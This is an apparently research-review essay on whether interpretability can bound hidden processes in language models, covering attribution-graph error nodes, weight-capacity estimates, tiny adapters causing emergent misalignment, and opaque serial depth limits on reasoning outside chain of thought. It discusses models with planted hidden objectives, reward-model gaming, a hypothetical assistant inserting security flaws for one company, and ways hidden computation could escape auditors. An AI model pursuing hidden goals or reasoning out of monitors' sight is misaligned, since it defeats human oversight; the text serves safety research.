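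Anthropic's auditing game, published two months before Nanda's essay, is evidence that incomplete tools can still be useful. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams that did not know the objective to find it. Autoencoders helped find it, although they explained only part of the model. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning had also worked, which made the task a less impressive demonstration of interpretability than it first appeared.

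Marks concludes more generally that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already. He accepts that people who hoped for an exhaustive account of a model's computation are right to be disappointed with autoencoders. Nanda's team has also moved away from that goal. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team now prioritizes methods it can test on concrete safety problems over trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

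The auditing game and Nanda's argument are compatible, because finding a planted objective is different from showing that no objective exists. A single success doesn't show how often auditors would fail, but repeated games could provide an estimate. If auditors found all of 59 independently planted objectives, they could be 95% confident that their method misses fewer than one in 20 such objectives. This bound would not depend on a noise floor or the size of the error, but it would apply only to hidden objectives that resemble the planted ones.

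## Error nodes in circuit graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The size of an error is not a measure of how much a particular answer depends on it. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for estimating this dependence one prompt at a time. The method represents a model's computation as a graph of features and collects whatever the features miss in "error nodes". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

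### Replacing the MLPs with features

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can put it in the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(k) lists the strengths of the features at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains the directions in which they write at layer ℓ, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

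ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active per token, and a normalized error of 21.7%. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalized error of 11.5%.

Replacing every MLP at once gives a less accurate copy than these figures suggest, because errors in early layers distort what later layers receive. For the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

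To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy by recording the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token, then adding it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected copy then reproduces the model's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections differ for every input.

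The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. With everything else fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where the errors come from.

### A small graph by hand

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found "Texas" features and "say a capital" features that both promoted "Austin". A much smaller graph with invented numbers shows how the method assigns influence.

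| Node | Inputs |
|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 5 from the token "Dallas", 5 from an error node |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 from the token "capital" |
| Output "Austin" | 6 from "Texas", 4 from "say a capital" |

The analyst ignores the signs of the inputs and divides each by the total for its node. "Austin" therefore gets 60% of its input from "Texas", which gets half of its own from the error. Multiplying the shares along each path gives its influence on the output:

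- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "Austin": 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "Austin": 1 × 0.4 = 0.40
- error → "Texas" → "Austin": 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

In this graph, 30% of the influence comes from the error. For graphs with thousands of nodes, the analyst puts the shares in a matrix A and adds up paths of every length with

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output without involving an error node, which is 0.70 here. The completeness score also counts partial explanations. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come directly from errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. "Austin" has a share of 1 and a weight of 1, "Texas" has 0.5 and 0.6, and "say a capital" has 1 and 0.4, so the score is 1.7 / 2 = 0.85.

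In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. They had pruned these graphs to make them readable, and they count pruned nodes as errors, so the 39% missing from the first replacement score may include some features. In a graph for another prompt, pruning from 236 nodes to 27 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.58.

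Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. Even in those cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method failed on a malware request that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused the request, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

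### Whether the error's share could be a bound

An analyst can't declare a model safe just because errors account for less than, say, 2% of the influence on its answers, since a small share can still be decisive. Suppose a feature turns on when its total input is above zero, and it receives +50 and −51 from other features and +2 from an error. The error supplies only 2 of the 103 units of influence, or 1.9%, but the feature would be off without it.

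A model with a hidden objective illustrates the problem. It had learned to cater to known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, including a bias towards chocolate in recipes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features for ordinary cooking. But when the researchers set the bias features to negative values, the answer changed to "vegetables". This is a stronger intervention than switching the features off, so it does not prove that their original activity determined the answer, but it suggests that an analyst could not safely dismiss them just because their contribution in the graph was small.

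Small influences can also combine. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer language model, including its attention layers, into simple parts. About 10,000 parts were in use, but on average only 205 mattered for any one token. Weakening the others by random amounts raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. They then used an algorithm to search for the most harmful way to weaken the same parts. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions, which is zero if nothing changes, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Guessing evenly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give at most about 10.8, so after 320 steps the model was confidently wrong.

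Such a combination may never occur in ordinary use, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete resistance to this search is necessarily desirable. But the result means that neither testing parts at random nor limiting each part's influence bounds what the parts can do together.

The graph is also a linear description of one prompt. A hidden process that is inactive on that prompt has a share of zero. If the analyst changes a feature, the errors stay constant in the graph, although they would change in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of such changes in the corrected copy and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

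The most serious gap for a bound is that the graphs don't explain where the model attends. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traced the answer to the "B" in the list of options but did not show why the model had attended to that option. A hidden process that controlled attention would not count as an error, so the replacement score could be a perfect 1 even if that process had determined the answer.

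The score also depends on the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rose with the number of turns across 300 conversations, for unclear reasons. With the same model and features, a long conversation could therefore meet a threshold that a short one failed.

Lindsey and colleagues do not present their method as a bound. They hope it will lead to safety audits, but consider it very likely that the current version would miss important safety-relevant computation. They would regard a failure to find problems in a model as only modest evidence of safety.

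### Deleting the errors

An analyst can instead delete the errors and see how the model's behaviour changes. This captures nonlinear effects that the share of influence leaves out. Running the 18-layer model with uncorrected transcoders was such a test, and it changed the most likely token half the time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) similarly classes the replacement score with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, but judges a whole replacement model by how closely its predictions match the original's.

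*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had already tested deletion on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Its graphs consist of autoencoder features and error nodes for the residual stream, the attention layers and the MLPs. The researchers scored a circuit, meaning a selected set of nodes, by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none).

Here m is performance on the task, measured with the circuit alone, with no nodes, or with the whole model. The researchers held nodes outside the circuit at their average values. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to recover most of the model's performance, but these could include error nodes, so the researchers also measured faithfulness without error nodes.

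*RelP* (2025) repeated the test and, like the earlier work, found that deleting the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted performance, while deleting those in the attention layers and MLPs did less damage. This is probably because everything earlier layers have computed passes through the residual stream. So even for a task as simple as verb agreement, the model relied heavily on information outside the features.

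Researchers can avoid error nodes by building circuits from the model's own neurons, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, but many neurons are hard to interpret. The paper's "completeness" score also differs from Anthropic's. It measures how well the model still does the task without the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0. This test could reveal a second mechanism outside the circuit that does the same job, but only on the inputs tested.

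### Explaining attention

In July 2025 Anthropic researchers addressed the gap in attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly one token attends to another. The score multiplies the two tokens' residual-stream vectors through a fixed matrix W. If each vector is the sum of its features f and an error e, and constant terms are left out, the score is

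(f₁ + e₁)ᵀ W (f₂ + e₂) = f₁ᵀWf₂ + f₁ᵀWe₂ + e₁ᵀWf₂ + e₁ᵀWe₂.

The analyst can split f₁ᵀWf₂ into contributions from pairs of features, but the other three terms all involve an error. In the multiple-choice example, this split showed that Haiku attended to option B because of "correct answer" features there. Kamath and colleagues supported this by changing those features and observing the effect on the answer. However, error nodes hid part of the computation that produced those features, so the explanation did not cover how Haiku identified the right answer.

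The method explains individual attention scores but not how attention depends on their relative sizes, so it misses cases where low scores on other tokens matter as much as a high score on the attended one. A later paper, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still describes the field as lacking tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

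### Training models to be easier to explain

Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made GPT-2 attend to fewer tokens. Researchers then needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer attention heads to account for 90% of the influence carried by attention. This training makes the explained part simpler but does not by itself reduce the errors left by transcoders.

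In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for which they trained small models with most weights set to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the circuits for simple tasks are easier to follow. The researchers checked their circuits by setting all activations outside them to their averages, which can remove variation that the model depends on. The circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

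### Open replications and larger models

Other groups have built similar graphs for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations published joint replications and extensions. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders and reports results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports average scores over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights.

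| Model | Replacement score | Completeness score | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B (*CLT-Forge*) | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | 20–30% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 0.617 | 0.902 | 27% |

In the larger model, about 38% of the influence on the output still came from error nodes. The difference between the rows may not be due to size alone, since the groups used different transcoders and prompts.

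Zhuo and colleagues also found that a transcoder with a larger error can have a better replacement score. A transcoder that left 32% of the variance unexplained scored 0.589, while one that left 28% unexplained scored 0.577. They attributed the higher score to the number of active features, which was 452 per token in the less accurate transcoder and 360 in the other. More active features create more paths for influence that bypass the error nodes.

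Larger transcoders would reduce the error, but slowly. In the range that Zhuo and colleagues tested, the unexplained variance fell in proportion to m^−0.16, where m is the number of features per layer. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features.

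## Bits in the weights: how much fits and how little is enough

Researchers measure a transcoder's error on activations, which differ from prompt to prompt, but a model's weights stay the same. A limit on how much the unexplained part of the weights could hold would therefore apply to every prompt, including one that triggers a rarely active process. Memorization experiments give rough figures for such a limit, but experiments with very small changes to a model suggest that a dangerous process could need far less capacity.

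### Measuring storage with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits small language models can store by training them on strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. A model that predicts ordinary text well may have learned English instead of memorizing the text.

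Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token from this vocabulary carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704. The stored information is

stored bits = entropy of the data − trained model's surprise at the data.

For example, if training reduces the surprise from 11 bits per token to 4, the model has stored 7 bits per token, or 448 bits per string.

The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total amount memorized levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters (the numbers set by training, nearly all of them weights) had a capacity of about 25 million bits. The average over models of different sizes was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Morris and colleagues summarize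 the result as about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Earlier estimates were lower. In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter by rounding models' weights to fewer digits, the same figure that work on single-layer networks had found between the 1960s and the 1980s. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to a different family of transformers, trained to memorize random labels, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. So the figure depends on the model and on what it has to memorize.

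### What 1% of a model could store

Suppose analysts have explained 99% of a model with 9 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the remaining 90 million could store about 3.2 × 10⁸ bits, or 40 megabytes. Other estimates of bits per parameter give different totals.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Storage in 90 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 9 MB |
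| Rounded weights (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 23 MB |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 40 MB |
| Size of the file, with 16-bit parameters | 16 | 180 MB |

Only the last row is a strict upper limit. Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Their figure is also an average over whole networks, so a small part of a network could hold more bits per parameter than the rest.

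Forty megabytes can hold the plain text of several dozen novels. Ninety million parameters is more than the 67 million in the entire language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into simple parts. The unexplained 1% could therefore contain a complete small language model, although the limit would rule out a secret copy of a large database.

### Storing features and computing with them

Experiments with random strings test how much a model can store, but a hidden process also has to compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied how many features a network can compute when the features share neurons. Their main example is the pairwise AND, a feature that is on only when two other features, such as "the user works for this company" and "the user wants code", are both on.

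The number of features that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n, as long as few are active at once, but the number of pairwise ANDs they can compute grows no faster than n²/log n. Doubling the number of neurons therefore allows at most about four times as many of these ANDs.

The proof counts the functions that a network might have to compute. Suppose it should be able to deliver the results of 1,000 ANDs in any order. There are 1,000! possible orders, each of which is a different function and needs different weights. To distinguish them, the weights must contain at least

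log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,529 bits.

A network needs roughly m log₂ m bits for m features. A matrix that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so if each weight stores a fixed number of bits, m log₂ m cannot grow faster than n². The argument works for any architecture and still holds if the network makes some mistakes. A network that may be wrong on 10% of inputs still needs log₂(800!) ≈ 6,567 bits.

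By this count, the 3.2 × 10⁸ bits in the unexplained 1% would be enough for about 14 million ANDs in an arbitrary arrangement. However, the theorem concerns families of functions, and a particular member can have a much shorter description than most. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that a single trained language model arguably falls outside their framework for this reason. The theorem therefore doesn't limit a given unexplained part to computing fewer than 14 million features.

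Hänni and colleagues give an example of a regular function that needs few neurons. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are on. A later layer computes whether features A and B are both on by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. Few features are on at once, so other pairs rarely interfere.

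One such layer makes every pair of features available, so the later layer only has to select which pair to read. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and specifying one takes 19 bits. A limit on the information in the later layer would count only those 19 bits.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a deep network of width d can imitate logical circuits of width about d^1.5, if it has extra layers to correct errors. Adler and Shavit's construction uses about √m × log m neurons to compute m ANDs, which is closer to their own limit. These results leave out constant factors and assume that features are either on or off, so they don't give a reliable figure for a real model's capacity.

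### What counts as 1% of the weights

An explanation rarely accounts for some weights completely and others not at all. Consider a matrix with four weights, written here row by row:

(3, 1; 1, 3) = (2, 2; 2, 2) + (1, −1; −1, 1).

The first part on the right adds the two inputs and the second takes their difference. Suppose an analyst understands only the first part. Half of the parts are then unexplained. The unexplained share by squared size is 4 out of 20, or 20%. All four individual weights are partly unexplained, because both parts contribute to each of them.

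Parameter decomposition offers a more definite way to divide up the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe a method that writes a network's parameters as a sum of parts, each of which the network uses on only some inputs. They tested it on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. The 2026 successor, which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to the 67-million-parameter language model, writes each weight matrix as

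W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each part uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the input points in direction v and outputs that amount in direction u. The remainder Δ is the unexplained part of the weights themselves. Training keeps Δ small and treats it as unimportant by definition.

Deleting Δ raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. This increase is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached 2.72 after 82% of its training. When Bushnaq and colleagues also deleted the parts that their method marked as unimportant for each token, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after only 8 to 12% of its training.

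A small Δ also doesn't prove that the parts explain anything. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a sham decomposition in which each training example has its own part that reproduces the model's output on that example. One further part contains everything else, and the method marks it as unimportant. Δ is zero, but the parts are only a lookup table. To exclude such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant parts is present. Their search for harmful combinations showed that their own decomposition only partly met this requirement. The decomposition also left out the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors, which contain about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters.

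Analysts could define the unexplained share as the number of bits needed to store Δ accurately enough to preserve the model's outputs. As with the error of sparse autoencoders, this number would fall slowly, because making Δ ten times smaller would save only about 3.3 bits per weight.

### Making a model misaligned with one small adapter

Researchers often retrain a model by leaving its weights unchanged and training an adapter, a much smaller set of added numbers. The smallest standard adapter for a matrix has rank one, so it has the form uvᵀ, like each part of the decomposition above.

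Such an adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice about one subject makes a model behave badly on others. Turner and colleagues introduced the rank-one design in 2025. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines how robust the effect is by training a single rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a dataset of risky financial advice. The largest matrices in this model's layers are 5,120 by 13,824, so a rank-one adapter for one matrix has at most 18,944 numbers, about a millionth of the number of weights in the model. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 38 kilobytes.

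*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sports. It used 168 prompts on other subjects and collected eight answers to each. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. The training data did not cover the subjects of the prompts, so the models must have drawn on what they already knew to give harmful answers. These rates do not show how small an adapter could produce them.

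### Raising maths scores with 26 bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced adapters much further. A rank-one adapter for every matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. In their design, called TinyLoRA, the new weights are

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the directions in which the original matrix W acts most strongly. The matrices P are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices can share.

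Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. In supervised training, it learned to imitate solutions from the dataset.

| Trained parameters | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
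| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Even a single parameter raised the score by about 4 points. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training does worse because the model has to learn every detail of the solutions, relevant or not, whereas a reward contains at most one bit per answer.

The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain. In a second comparison, with harder training problems, the same model rose from 88.2% to 91.8% with 13 parameters. That starting score came from another team's measurements, so the 15-point gain in the first comparison may partly reflect how the researchers ran the test. Across six maths benchmarks, however, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, which raised it to 55.2%.

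Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. Their experiments covered only maths.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) extends the comparison to translation and following instructions. It measures the length of the shortest program that gets a particular model to a target score. When models had only been pretrained on large amounts of text, strong performance often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After later training turned them into assistants, less than a kilobyte was enough.

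### Selecting a capability and containing one

Twenty-six bytes are too few to contain a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that the update changed the model's style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. If so, the update selects a capability already in the rest of the model.

Selecting features takes very little information. Choosing one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits, and linking one feature to another takes about 40. The coding assistant that plants a security flaw for one company may have one feature that recognizes the company and another that represents insecure code, which it needs for legitimate reviews. If an analyst had explained both features, only the link between them would be hidden. The 3.2 × 10⁸ bits in the unexplained 1% could specify about 8 million such links.

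A hidden process can plan without containing its own planner, because an assistant that can organize a trip or a software project already has one. A small unexplained part of the model could give that planner a different goal, and all the planning would then take place in features that the analyst has explained and considers harmless.

Studies of reasoning models support this picture, with some qualifications. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) builds a hybrid in which a base model with no reasoning training writes the text, while a classifier taken from a reasoning model decides when to activate each of the base model's reasoning mechanisms. The researchers concluded that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training a single vector and adding it to the activations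 at one layer recovered much of the gain from retraining the whole model.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction extracted from a base model's activations. Adding this direction to the activations of the corresponding reasoning model made that model backtrack, meaning that it abandoned a line of thought and tried another. The same direction did not make the base model backtrack. Reasoning training had therefore reused an existing direction but also changed how the model responded to it. A count of the bits needed to select the direction would miss that change.

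Bushnaq and colleagues made a selection of this kind by hand. They changed the direction in which one rank-one part writes so that their model completed emoticons with the letter "o". They chose this behaviour because it seemed to depend on only a few parts. The edit also had some side effects.

A small update can select only from what the model already contains. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of the performance of full training. If this pattern holds for other abilities, a given number of unexplained bits becomes more dangerous as models improve, because the models contain more for those bits to select.

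A storage limit would have to be extremely low to prevent selection. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 208 bits correspond to 58 parameters, so analysts would have to explain all but 58 of the 9 billion parameters. A small message criterion would need an even lower limit on message length, since a single link takes only about 40 bits. Listing the dangerous capabilities in the explained part and checking what can activate each one may be more practical. For a planner, for example, analysts would then need to show that every influence on its goal comes from explained features.

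### Whether the byte counts omit information

The 26-byte figure leaves out the information in the choice of subspace, the small set of weight changes that the 13 numbers can produce. That choice adds little information because TinyLoRA derives the subspace from the model's own weights and from random matrices, which a program can generate from a short seed. The researchers also compared learning rates and adapter designs, but choosing the best of 1,000 setups would add only 10 bits.

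The 26 bytes do not include the code for the formula itself. The program lengths in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* are a fairer measure in this respect, because a complete program includes its instructions. These program lengths are still below a kilobyte for models that have been through the later training.

Most of the information in the subspace comes from the original weights. A hidden process in the same model could use those weights too, so it is reasonable to leave them out when counting how much information the hidden part must add. But an update with a short description can still change many weights. If all the matrices share the same 13 numbers, the update slightly changes almost every weight in them, and an analyst who counted altered weights would call it a change to nearly the whole model.

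The objection also applies to the training data. The reinforcement learning on GSM8K went through 7,500 problems three times, with four answers to each problem per pass. At one bit per reward, this supplied at most 90,000 bits. But apart from the few bits involved in choosing the setup, everything the finished model retained from those rewards had to fit into the 208-bit update, and information it did not retain cannot affect its answers.

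Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use this reasoning to guarantee how well a retrained model will do on new problems. With high probability, its accuracy is at least its average accuracy on the training problems minus

(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

Here C is the length of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 456,285 maths problems, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, an update of 5,000 bits lowers the guarantee by 7.0 percentage points, and one of 208 bits lowers it by 1.5.

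The formula contains no term for the training procedure, so Zhu and colleagues were able to train a much larger adapter first and then transfer what it learned to a tiny one. The tiny adapter kept 84 to 97% of the larger one's accuracy. In four fields, including maths and programming, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the original 4-billion-parameter model. The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

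The training procedure affects how likely a small, dangerous change is to arise. The values of the 13 parameters came from a search guided by tens of thousands of graded answers, and their size in bytes does not measure how much searching that took. Supervised training of the same model, with the same number of trainable parameters, reached only 83%. The byte counts show how small a hidden change could be, but estimating how often training produces one would require studying training itself.

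## Limits on reasoning that leaves no written trace

A hidden link of 40 bits could give a model's own planner a new goal, but the planning would still take many steps, each depending on the one before. A transformer can take only a limited number of such steps before it has to write a token. Some researchers therefore try to limit the length of hidden computation instead of the amount of information behind it.

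### Why the steps run out

Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Information can move to a later layer or, through attention, to a later token, but it cannot return to an earlier layer. A chain of dependent steps inside the model therefore ends at the last layer, however long the text is.

After the last layer, the model can continue a chain of dependent steps only by writing a token, which it then reads at the first layer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If one pass through the layers allows 2,000 dependent steps, writing 1,000 tokens allows up to two million, but the model can take at most 2,000 in a row without leaving a trace in the text. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token can carry at most 18 bits from the last layer back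 to the first.

Some problems seem to need long chains of steps. Complexity theorists believe that certain kinds of planning can't be done in a few sequential steps, even with a huge number of processors working in parallel. These results describe what happens as problems grow, so they don't show how large a plan a particular model could make without writing anything down.

### Counting the depth of a small network

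Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this argument quantitative. They describe a computation as a circuit of simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or transforms a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path, so gates that run in parallel do not add to it.

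The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

depth(f) = minimum over circuits C of (longest path in C).

The number of gates must be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Otherwise, a giant lookup table with the answer to every possible input could make a network look much shallower than it is.

The analyst then marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as the prompt and the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points.

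One example network from Brown-Cohen and colleagues has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two gates can each add a pair at the same time and a third can then add the two sums.

| Layer | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Steps |
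|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Nine is only an upper bound on this network's depth. A graph of the network's output against its single input consists of straight segments, and the definition allows one gate to compute any such function, so the true depth is 1. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is probably intractable, so analysts count the steps in any circuit that works, since the true depth cannot be greater.

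### Upper bounds for language models

Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n steps, so depth grows slowly with the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the depth of Gemma 3 1B on a text of T tokens at 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, so doubling the text adds eight steps. They also wrote a program that derives a bound from a network's code within seconds. Its bounds are somewhat too high because it misses shortcuts that a person would find.

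| Model, at its maximum text length | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, reached only 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do the work of several. Of the model's 26 layers, 22 attend only to nearby tokens and take 73 steps each, while the other four attend to the whole text and take 79. Choosing the output token takes another 32:

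22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

Bounds can be compared only if they use the same counting rules. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep a model's design secret report its depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years.

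Greater depth does not always allow a model to do more reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 of the steps counted as depth come from repeatedly normalizing small tables of 16 numbers, which uses no trained weights. Sheffield and colleagues consider this model's high score a flaw in their definition of depth.

### Designs that change the limit

A mixture-of-experts model can gain parameters without gaining depth, because the experts in a layer run in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave a bound of 4,096 steps for one such model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They used a text of 512 tokens for the first model and the maximum length for Gemma, but by their formula for Gemma, the difference in length accounts for only about 128 steps of the gap.

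Other designs create long paths that never pass through text.

| Design | How it passes information on | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | A hidden state moves from token to token | Grows with layers plus tokens |
| Looped transformer | The same layers run several times per token | Depth of one pass × number of loops |
| Latent reasoning | The last layer's vector replaces the written token | Depth of one pass × number of reasoning steps |
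| Unreadable memory | Stored activations carry over between queries | No fixed limit |

A latent-reasoning model with a depth of 2,000 per pass could take two million dependent steps in 1,000 passes without writing anything. Some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, raise the depth only moderately, because a much shallower circuit can compute the same result as the recurrence.

The bound can also depend on what the analyst considers readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over many passes, with both tokens and vectors carried from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 608,016 if nobody can read these intermediate states, which is 28.6 times the bound for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, the bound is 23,571, which is 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound.

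Sheffield and colleagues would count the vectors as unreadable. Under their rule, a readable point must output tokens whose meanings the model learned from human material such as text, code or images. Developers must not add outputs with no such meaning or modify the model to use its tokens as a code for other data. Analysts can apply this rule before training. However, a model's depth stays the same even if ordinary training later makes its written reasoning unintelligible.

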